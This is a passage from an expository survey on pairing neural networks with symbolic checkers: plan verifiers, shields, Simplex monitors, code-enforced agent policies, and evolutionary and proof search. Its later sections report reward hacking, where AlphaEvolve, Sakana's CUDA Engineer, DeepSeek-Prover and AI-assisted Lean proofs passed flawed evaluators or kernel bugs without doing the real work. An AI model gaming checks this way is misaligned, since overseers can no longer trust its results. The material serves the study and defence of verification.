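In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy the translation loses. They gave language models a task and a plan in ordinary language and had them write a formal model of the plan and a formula for its goal. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly. The F1 score below combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share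 of valid plans that were accepted. It excludes cases with no usable verdict.

| Model | Method | F1 score | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Through NuSMV | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Through NuSMV | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 80.0% | 0% |

Both models did worse with the exact checker than without it, and GPT-5 took about three times as long. Most of GPT-5's errors were safe ones. It rejected about 7 per cent of the valid plans, but fewer than 1 per cent of the plans it accepted were invalid.

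The score can also miss bad translations. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully capturing the plan's intent. If the plan happened to be valid anyway, the verdict still counts as correct. With a formal model, though, a person can read the file and find the mistake. The framework of Kambhampati and colleagues relies on this. Language models may help write domain models and goals, but an expert approves the domain model once per domain, and the user helps settle the goal once per problem.

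The alternative is to hide the formal problem from the model. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 translate PDDL files into plain English and checked the translations by hand. The models under test saw only the English, while the hidden PDDL determined whether each action was legal and whether the goal had been reached.

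The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the run, the best result was 40 per cent, although an agent could have written the whole plan first and then followed it. Agents checked the current state before only 7 per cent of their actions. Acting step by step cost about 3 cents per run, compared with 0.7 cents for planning in advance.

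Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. A more durable finding comes from a design in which a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. This review didn't raise any model's success rate, and illegal actions ended about as many runs as before. The researchers recommend that a sound validator intercept illegal actions instead, but they leave open whether the agents would then recover.

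Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. A plan checker can't help much here, because it can reject many plans without showing that no valid plan exists. A complete planner can show this by searching every reachable state, provided there are finitely many.

### Proofs for a whole domain

A verifier like VAL checks one plan for one problem. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, have a language model write a program that solves every problem in a domain, together with a proof that it does. Both are in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of problems that the program must handle and $G(I)$ the plan it returns for problem $I$, the theorem is

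$$\forall I \in \mathcal{I}:\; G(I) \text{ is valid for } I.$$

This makes the program sound and complete for all of $\mathcal{I}$, which usually contains infinitely many problems. GPT-5.6-Sol produced a program and an accepted proof for 12 of 13 standard domains. It started from strategy outlines from earlier work, which Stein and colleagues had checked and, where necessary, revised.

An ordinary program with no language model in it translates the PDDL into Lean, and the user specifies which problems belong to $\mathcal{I}$, which closes most of the route described above. Stein and colleagues also check that the model hasn't altered the theorem, redefined Lean's notation or relied on extra axioms, and they recheck the finished code from scratch. The guarantee still depends on the user's specification, because the proof doesn't cover problems that come up in practice but that the specification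 leaves out.

Even this theorem doesn't determine which valid plan the program returns. In one domain, a man walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners and uses each one to tighten a single nut at the end. In the strategy that Stein and colleagues describe, he picks up every spanner. A program that had him stop collecting spanners once he had enough would return shorter plans, and the theorem would also hold for that program.

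### Heuristics written by a model

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have the language model write a *heuristic* for a classical planner instead of proposing plans. The heuristic is a function that estimates how many actions remain between a given state and the goal. From each state it explores, the planner uses the rules to work out every state it can reach in one action and adds those states to a queue. It then continues from the queued state with the lowest estimate, and stops when it reaches the goal.

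For each domain, the model wrote 25 heuristics as Python code, and the planner kept the one that did best on practice tasks. After that, the planner did not call the model again. Because the planner generates the options from the rules, every plan it finds is valid, even if the heuristic is bad.

This is also a clean swap test because only the heuristic changed. The planner solved 120 of 720 test tasks with no guidance, 243 with FF, a standard hand-designed heuristic, and 373 with heuristics written by DeepSeek R1. Even in a much faster planner, the best traditional heuristic the researchers tried solved 324. All the experiments cost about $7 in model fees. For tasks that people have already formalised, having a language model write heuristics is far cheaper than having it write each plan.

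The model still influences which plan the system produces. In Blocksworld, R1's heuristic consistently led to shorter plans than FF did. In Miconic, a domain about lifts, its plans became longer than FF's as the tasks grew. Several had up to 1,500 steps, while FF's never exceeded 800.

The four-block example shows how this happens. R1's Blocksworld heuristic adds 1 for each misplaced block named in the goal and 2 for every block on top of it. In the starting state, A is misplaced with C on top, so the estimate is 3. Moving C to the table or onto D lowers it to 1. Because the two moves tie, whether D ends up buried depends on which one the planner considers first. Plans 2 and 3 are both valid, but a heuristic that added a small penalty for stacking C on D would lead the planner to plan 2, while one that rewarded it would lead to plan 3.

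A heuristic can also cause an omission if it wrongly gives a state an infinite estimate, because a planner that discards such states will never search beyond it. Corrêa and colleagues warn about this in their prompt. Time limits have a similar effect, as search budgets did in the chess engines. But the heuristic is short code that people can read, test and replace. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) makes the same case for heuristics written in Rust, and extends the method to tasks that existing planning languages can't yet express.

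### Near-duplicate proposals

Asking the model for several valid plans gives the executive a choice only if the plans differ. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Using several models as proposers may not help much, because the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

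Those numbers overstate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

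Counting ideas is more informative for an executive than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 per cent compared time to a river. If an executive drew three of these answers at random, there would be a 62 per cent chance that all three were rivers. With ten answers, the chance would still be 20 per cent. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most lists would be more varied than this.

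Neither group tested plans, and a formal task may allow more or less variety than a metaphor does. In a formal domain, though, the executive can check for duplicates exactly by simulating each plan and comparing the states it passes through. Ten versions of plan 3 that all bury D would count as one option. The controller could then ask for a different plan, and Kambhampati and colleagues already suggest varying the prompts to draw candidates from other parts of the search space. This might work, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse.

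## Shields and governors that veto a network's actions

If a plan checker rejects a bad plan, the system loses only some time. An aircraft flown by a network can't wait for a better proposal, so a system that vetoes the network's commands needs a safe action ready at every moment. Engineers had designed such systems before they used neural networks as controllers.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safe controller can halt the machine or keep it stable. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge, and switches to the safe controller when the machine comes too close to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical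 Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safe controller is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The monitor must switch controllers while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no safety limit, from *recoverable* states, where the safe controller can avoid breaking a limit at any later time. A robot moving at its top speed of 4 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs $4^2/(2\times 2)=4$ metres to stop. At that speed, a position 3 metres from a wall is admissible but not recoverable. If the monitor checks every half second, the robot can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start braking once the wall is less than 6 metres away.

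Until then, the network drives without restriction, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how well it drives. *S3A* (2012) notes that the safety properties hold even if the complex controller is faulty or infected with malware, and it lists pacemakers and avionics among the uses. As in the budget votes, though, the guarantee sets only a minimum.

In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the network and retrain it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove in advance that the safe controller is safe, because checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, this design provably prevented collisions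 in groups of F-16 aircraft under neural control, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

### Computing a shield

Engineers have to design a Simplex monitor's switching rule separately for each system. A *shield* is a similar safeguard, but an algorithm computes it from a safety rule and a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

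One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn when to open the valve so as to use as little energy as possible.

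The algorithm treats this as a game between the system and its environment:

1. Combine the safety rule and the model into one set of states. Each state records the water level and what the valve has done recently. The tank has 602 of them.
2. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if the environment can behave in such a way that every available action leads to a lost state. Repeat until there are no more states to mark.
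4. Call the remaining states $W$, the *winning region*.

If $\text{Next}(g,a)$ is the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $g$, the shield permits

$$\{a : \text{Next}(g,a) \subseteq W\}.$$

For the tank, this means the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, it must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. Starting from 93, the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The valve also must not close when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank.

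A check that looked only one second ahead would miss this. Suppose the level is 95 litres, water flows in at the maximum rate, and nobody is using any.

| Second | Level | Action | Next level | One-second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | Open the valve | 97 | Permitted |
| 1 | 97 | Keep it open | 99 | Permitted |
| 2 | 99 | Keep it open | 101 | Forbidden |

At second 2, closing the valve would break the three-second rule and leaving it open would flood the tank. Neither of the first two steps broke a rule, but together they left no permitted action, so the shield forbids the first step.

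However, the shield can only prevent bad outcomes that its rule and model cover. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres raises the level to 102. The construction also counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, so after such a fault the shield may permit any action. And an agent that saves energy by keeping the tank nearly empty breaks no rule, even if the household needs 30 litres every morning. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the method's main downside, but argue that without one there is no way to know which actions are safe when safety depends on the state of the environment.

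### Masking options or correcting the output

A shield can *mask* unsafe actions before the network chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Masking reverses the usual roles in a hybrid system, because the symbolic part supplies the candidate actions and the network selects one.

The two methods can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the network chooses X 60 per cent of the time, Y 30 per cent and Z 10 per cent, and X is unsafe. If the shield masks X and the other probabilities scale up in proportion, the system does Y 75 per cent of the time and Z 25 per cent. If the shield instead replaces X with Z, the system does Y 30 per cent of the time and Z 70 per cent. In the basic correcting design, the shield picks an arbitrary safe replacement, so it makes more of the decisions but has no information about which safe action is best. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in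 which the network submits a ranking and the shield takes the first safe action on it, which returns most of the choice to the network.

A shield can correct the actions of a network that has already finished training. But a network that trains with a correcting shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them with safe ones. The shield then has to stay on after training.

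Designers of both masking and correcting shields want to leave the network as much choice as safety allows. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) formally requires a masking shield to offer every safe action, and it lets a correcting shield change the network's output only when safety would otherwise be at risk.

In the experiments, shields usually helped learning as well as safety. A simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield kept the agent from breaking two rules about surfacing and did not change its performance. Agents controlling the water tank found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. These were all small simulations for which the researchers could write an adequate model.

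### How much choice a veto removes

A choice among $n$ equally available options carries $\log_2 n$ bits. If a shield forbids 3 of 10 actions, it removes

$$\log_2 10-\log_2 7 \approx 3.32-2.81 = 0.51 \text{ bits},$$

and leaves about 2.8 bits to the network. Over 100 such decisions, the shield removes 51 bits and leaves 281, or roughly $10^{84}$ permitted sequences. To settle a decision completely, it would have to forbid nine of the ten actions.

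This calculation does not account for how likely the network was to choose a forbidden action. If that probability is $F$, masking changes the network's behaviour by $\log_2\frac{1}{1-F}$ bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measured in bits. The change is 0.014 bits if $F$ is 1 per cent and 3.3 bits if $F$ is 90 per cent, so a shield changes little about a network that already behaves safely.

Neither number measures how much harm the shield prevents. The three forbidden actions may be the only ones that could kill someone, in which case half a bit matters a great deal.

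### Three places to put a precondition

Some rules concern whether an action is possible or sensible, such as not closing a gripper until it has reached the block. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared three ways to give a learning agent such preconditions for *structural* actions, which change the world, like grasping or opening a door. A neural network handled navigation.

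- The *verifier* leaves training alone and acts only when the trained agent is in use. It blocks a structural action whose preconditions don't hold.
- The *enforcer* applies the rule during training too. Structural actions happen automatically as soon as their preconditions hold, so the network learns only to navigate.
- The *learner* trains a network to reproduce the rule and then uses that network without any outside check.

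The verifier does more than veto. If the network proposes no structural action and exactly one is legal, the verifier carries it out.

In the first test, an agent in a maze had to find a key hidden in a box, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a ball. The second test used a simulated robot arm that moved a block, and the third used a taxi on a map of Astoria, New York, with 741 junctions. The table gives success rates in per cent for the maze and the taxi, with the reported spread.

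| Placement | Maze | Taxi, unfamiliar trips |
|---|---|---|
| No precondition rule | 88.8 ± 6.1 | Not applicable |
| Verifier | 90.0 ± 8.4 | 70.8 ± 2.2 |
| Enforcer | 98.2 ± 0.3 | 68.4 ± 4.4 |
| Learner | 93.8 ± 7.3 | 64.0 ± 2.1 |

The taxi task has no baseline because its network only navigates and can't pick up or drop off a passenger by itself. The learner did worst on this task despite six times as much training. Its routes were 11 per cent longer than the shortest routes, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for the other two. With the robot arm, the baseline succeeded about 97 per cent of the time. The enforcer and learner reached that level after roughly 100,000 steps instead of 250,000. The verifier played no part in training, so it couldn't speed it up.

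Oswald and colleagues conclude that it is best to apply a known rule while the agent learns. The enforcer's maze result supports this well, but the verifier's gain of 1.2 points in the maze is far smaller than the spread. In the taxi test, the verifier's lead of 2.4 points over the enforcer is weak evidence that it is better there, because the lead is only about half the enforcer's spread.

The difference in guarantees is clearer than the difference in success rates. The verifier and enforcer evaluate the rule itself before every structural action, so no illegal structural action can occur if the rule is right and the state description is accurate. The learner has only an approximation of the rule, stored in its weights. Training makes that approximation accurate on average over the situations the agent met, but the learner can still make an error in the next one. Even if it were right 99.9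 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions.

Under the enforcer, the maze network can only turn the agent left or right or move it forward, but it still determines where the agent goes and therefore which structural actions become legal. For example, the agent can't get the key unless the network steers it toward the box.

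### GRACE

The rules so far concern water levels and grippers. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, apply a similar division to moral rules. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, has three modules that act in turn:

$$\Phi = \text{Moral}(o), \qquad a' = \text{Decide}(\Phi, o), \qquad a = \text{Guard}(a', \Phi, o).$$

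The moral module uses an observation $o$ to derive $\Phi$, a set of permissible *types* of action, such as "protect this information". It reasons in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, with rules that link facts to types of action. Some rules take priority over others. The decision-making module, which can be a neural network, proposes a specific action $a'$. The guard blocks $a'$ if it does not belong to a type in $\Phi$.

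The main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant whose two rules are to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger. The moral module then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

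In another message, the patient announces the same plan but asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting the danger now conflicts with following the patient's wishes, and no priority ranks one above the other. The moral module therefore permits both, and the neural module decides whether to call for help. If it proposes a call, the guard can check that the number is an emergency number. The logic has narrowed the assistant's options to two types of action, but the neural module's choice between them determines whether anyone comes to help the patient.

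Jahn and colleagues intend this, because the network can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would work. The adviser can add the missing priority later, but until then the network, not the symbolic layer, makes the most important decision in the example.

GRACE has no measured results yet. Its evaluation consists of scenarios like these and two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance and add computing time, how reliably the system follows them, and how well it learns from human advisers.

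An earlier prototype shows why a shield isn't enough for some moral rules. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) simulated a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It must not push anyone off, and it must rescue people who fall into the water. A shield can enforce the prohibition by blocking moves, but it can't carry out a rescue, so Dargasz trains a network to do that. Dargasz reports promising first tests as well as limitations in the design.

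### When a veto is enough

If people can specify the harm in advance, it may not matter that the network keeps most of the choice. An airline that uses an AI agent for customer service needs to know that the agent can't cancel someone else's ticket, but it matters much less which of several polite replies the agent sends.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, make this case with evidence from three sets of test tasks, for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behaviour, or 74 per cent. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on the ticket. They then ran the agents with and without the checks, giving both versions the full policy in their instructions.

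| Tasks | Model | Broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Completed, no checks | Completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations of these rules fell to zero by construction. When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62 per cent of tasks without the checks, and in 78 per cent when it also had cruder tools. The checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, and the gains were statistically significant on two of the three sets of tasks, though the gains on the airline tasks could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a safer way, much as STARS got better goals from a language model by explaining why it rejected earlier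 ones.

The checks leave out some requirements, so the zeros don't show that the agent met all of them. A language model wrote the medical policy, and the researchers left out ten enforceable rules that required a medical expert, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Hong and colleagues also found four kinds of requirement that their checks couldn't enforce: the agent's tone, a ban on made-up information, some prescribed sequences of steps, and anything that needs common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program could block compensation until the customer types that exact word, but this is a cruder rule.

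Some harms also depend on what an agent does over many steps. The water-tank shield could look ahead because it had a model of the tank. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that shielding requires knowledge of how actions lead to danger, which language-model agents' environments don't provide. Most of Hong and colleagues' checks avoid this difficulty by examining one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence, as the one-second check on the tank could.

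*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* gives the example of an agent that must not help anyone produce weapons. Suppose a user asks for one harmless-looking piece of information in each of several sessions. The symbolic memory can record all the requests but can't assess whether the combination is dangerous. The network might recognise the danger, but it receives only the current session. The user could therefore get what they need to produce a weapon even if both parts work correctly. The paper proposes training the network to look for relevant records and designing the memory to supply them.

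This may well be the only practical approach to such goals. A rule such as "refuse if the combined information is dangerous" is easy to enforce once something has judged the danger, but if a network makes that judgement, the veto is only as reliable as the network.

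## Program and proof search where candidates find gaps in the scorer

In a search for a computer program or a mathematical proof, an ordinary program can judge the candidates, so the verdict doesn't have to depend on a network. In several such systems, a language model writes the candidates and an automatic scorer alone decides which ones to keep. The search then builds on those candidates, so the scorer and any mistakes in it have more influence than they would in a single choice from a list.

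### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve both look for programs that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with a puzzle about graphs: connect 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A conventional search would add and remove lines one at a time. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change a program that draws the lines:

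1. A person supplies a simple starting program, an evaluator and some advice on the problem.
2. The system samples a few of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits, which produce new programs.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result, for example by counting the lines.
5. The best programs join the population, and the cycle returns to step 2.

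FunSearch evolved one short function and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. The programs it evolves are usually search procedures, each given a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best construction so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates that the model didn't write.

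Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Unlike best-of-n, an evolutionary loop has no fixed limit on how much it can raise a candidate's probability, because each round starts from the highest-scoring candidates of the last one and the gains multiply. A good scorer can therefore lead the search to programs that the language model would almost never write on its own.

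Two comparisons show that the proposer still matters when the evaluator is fixed. On a fairly easy problem about inequalities, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but still beat the published record for a few dollars. The harder problem was to find small *Nikodym sets*, where every point of a finite space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions for this problem.

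The other comparison changed only the prompt. In a plane of $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found Nikodym sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, and it eventually found such sets.

### How selection finds the gaps

In the graph puzzle, the best legal graph has 175 lines. Suppose the programmer writes an evaluator that forbids triangles but forgets to forbid loops of four. A program can then split the points into two groups of 25 and join every point in one group to every point in the other. This graph has no triangles and scores $25\times 25=625$, so the search discards the 175-line graph in favour of this illegal one.

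Such a program may be rare at first, but it doesn't stay rare. Let $x_t$ be the share of new programs in round $t$ that exploit the gap. Suppose these outscore all the others, the system keeps the top fraction $q$ as parents, and an edited copy of an exploiting program still exploits the gap with probability $r$. If honest programs never turn into exploiting ones, then

$$x_{t+1} = r\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{x_t}{q}\right).$$

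The share grows whenever $r$ is greater than $q$. With $q=0.1$ and $r=0.5$, it rises from one program in 10,000 to 31 per cent in five rounds, after which every parent exploits the gap. This calculation does not depend on any goal the language model may have. Random edits would have the same effect if some of them exploited the gap, though they would probably take longer.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve also keeps separate subpopulations and rewards variety. This should slow a takeover by one kind of program, but it doesn't fix flaws in the evaluator, which scores every subpopulation.

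### Leaky verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues met this problem and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that their code sometimes checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator that tests only whole numbers will accept $x(x-1)$ as never negative, although it equals $-\tfrac14$ at $x=\tfrac12$. Some experiments also relied on answers from cheap language models, and the search exploited their errors.

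Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, gives a geometric example in a blog post that neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale* reproduces. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Computers round numbers, so the first verifier counted two distances as equal if they were close enough. The proposals passed this test but were not in the spirit of the problem.

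It is easy to see why a tolerance leaves room for this. If corners $a$ and $b$ nearly coincide, their distances from any other corner $v$ are nearly the same, since

$$\big||v-a|-|v-b|\big| \le |a-b|.$$

Bunched corners can therefore pass as equidistant. Exact arithmetic removes the gap, at the cost of more work for whoever writes the verifier.

A separate check can also catch what the evaluator misses. For one three-dimensional problem, another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's construction and a proof that it was correct. The researchers compared the formula with the sizes they had measured, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

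Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the unstated constraints that led it to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because finding the constraints missing from an evaluator takes much longer than writing its first version.

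### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines language models with evolutionary search. It was meant to write faster CUDA kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics chips. Its evaluator was supposed to check that each routine gave the right output and then measure its speed. In *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) quotes the company's claim that the routines ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

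Outside users tested the published routines within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana credits a user called main_horse with finding that the system could "cheat". In some cases, a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let routines avoid the correctness check. Without that check, a routine can score higher on speed by doing less of the work.

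Sakana strengthened its evaluation code and said it would revise its claims, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*. The users had found the flaw by running the routines in an environment that the search had never used to select candidates. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of AI agent runs, applies the same idea systematically by withholding realistic tests from the agents.

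Gaps like this are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works at the command line. In 323 of them, or 16 per cent, a leading model that had seen only the task description could pass the automatic check without doing the task. People had written most of these checks by hand. Zhong and colleagues propose automating the repair with a system in which one part attacks each check and another patches it.

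### What Lean checks

Lean, the language in which GPT-5.6-Sol wrote its proofs about planning programs, has a much stricter scorer. In Lean a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". People and language models usually write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction" that generate the expression, rather than writing it out in full. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the expression against the rules of logic.

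Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. The developer ammkrn, who writes about Lean's design, explains that a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated because it has to produce a proof in the kernel's language. The same applies to a language model that writes tactics. If the model makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, when Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the files it imports. The kernel can check only what it receives. An author can also mark a missing step with "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom, so a careful reader lists the axioms a theorem depends on and looks for any beyond the three standard ones.

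### Proofs that bypassed the kernel

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained language models to write Lean proofs. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and each candidate earned a reward of 1 if the checking software accepted it and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition. The smaller model solved fewer overall, but its solutions included 13 problems the larger model had missed. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets, which they presented as a skill it had discovered in training.

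Readers on the Lean community's forum were suspicious within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread that Jiang started, one reader pointed out that both of the smaller model's proofs in the appendix used a command for searching Lean's library and otherwise proved almost nothing. Others ran the proofs through different software, which reported them as incomplete.

According to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, the search command can leave a gap in a proof, which Lean should report. Because of a bug in Lean's front end, the software around the kernel, Lean didn't report the gap in a certain kind of proof and never sent that proof to the kernel. At least three published proofs were affected. The unusual technique was one way to trigger the bug, so some of the 13 extra solutions may have been false, though the discussion doesn't establish how many.

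Listing the axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the bug. *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for proof search, bans the command by default, and *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes another laboratory's interface with added protection against false positives.

Exploiting the bug didn't require recognizing it. If one of the 32 candidates passes, training makes similar proofs more likely, whatever the reason it passed. A commenter on Rute's list observed that the model was producing correct proofs by the standard it was trained on, and recommended using the strictest available checker during training. That recommendation seems right to me, because a check applied only afterwards can remove false proofs but can't undo what the model has learned.

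### Flaws in the kernel itself

The Lean manual's advice depends on whether a proof is an honest attempt or may be meant to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For these it recommends the tool *comparator*. A person writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the candidate proof in isolation. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a proof that passes has the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel.

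In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False". Lean's developers released a fix one hour after the report, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

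One defence is to recheck the proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote. One such kernel, nanoda, is written in Rust (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "nanoda"*), and another, lean4lean, is written in Lean. The table draws on release notes from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

| Fixed in 2026 | Flaw | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
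| 22 July | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could mislead it | Comparator |
| 28 July | Incomplete check of nested data types | Up-to-date nanoda, but not comparator alone |
| 21 August | Comparisons could depend on earlier ones | nanoda |
| 21 August | Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda at the time |
| 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | nanoda |

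A second checker helps less against a search than against honest mistakes. If an honest error gets past each of two checkers one time in 1,000, independently, it gets past both one time in a million. But a search that rewards acceptance needs only one proof that gets past both, however unusual that proof is. Kumar demonstrated this with the July flaw. Nanoda didn't have that flaw, but it had an unrelated bug, and a single proof could exploit both.

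Flaws also continued to appear outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of an error in a text-handling function. The security company found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These flaws cast little doubt on ordinary Lean proofs. Exploiting most of them requires a carefully built, very strange proof, which a mathematician reading the argument would notice. The flaws matter more when a system generates proofs in bulk and rewards whatever passes, and nobody reads the results.

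### True proofs of the wrong statement

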